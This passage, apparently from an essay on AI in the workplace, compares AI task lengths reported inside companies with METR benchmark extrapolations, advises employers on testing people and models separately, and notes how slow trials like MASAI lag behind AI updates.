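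Figures from inside AI companies suggest that AI lags considerably in ordinary work behind its performance on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that AI managed inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If ordinary work followed the extrapolated trend, a factor of 33 would amount to a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolated.

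An employer should therefore expect the right division of work to change quickly for programming and other digital work that a computer can check, and more slowly for hardship decisions. An employer can infer almost nothing from METR's figures about lifting a frail person out of bed. Where the division is likely to change, the most useful test is to measure the person, the machine and the pair separately, and to repeat this with each new model. Dismissing experienced clerks a year too early is harder to correct than keeping a clerk a year too long, which wastes a salary, because the firm may then have to look for veterans, as Ford did.

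Rare failures are the hardest to track. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and reported its result on interval cancers almost five years later, because counting those cancers required tens of thousands of women and two years of follow-up. A developer can update the AI many times in that period. A hospital then has to choose between the version the trial tested and a newer one that may be better, but whose effect on missed cancers nobody has measured.
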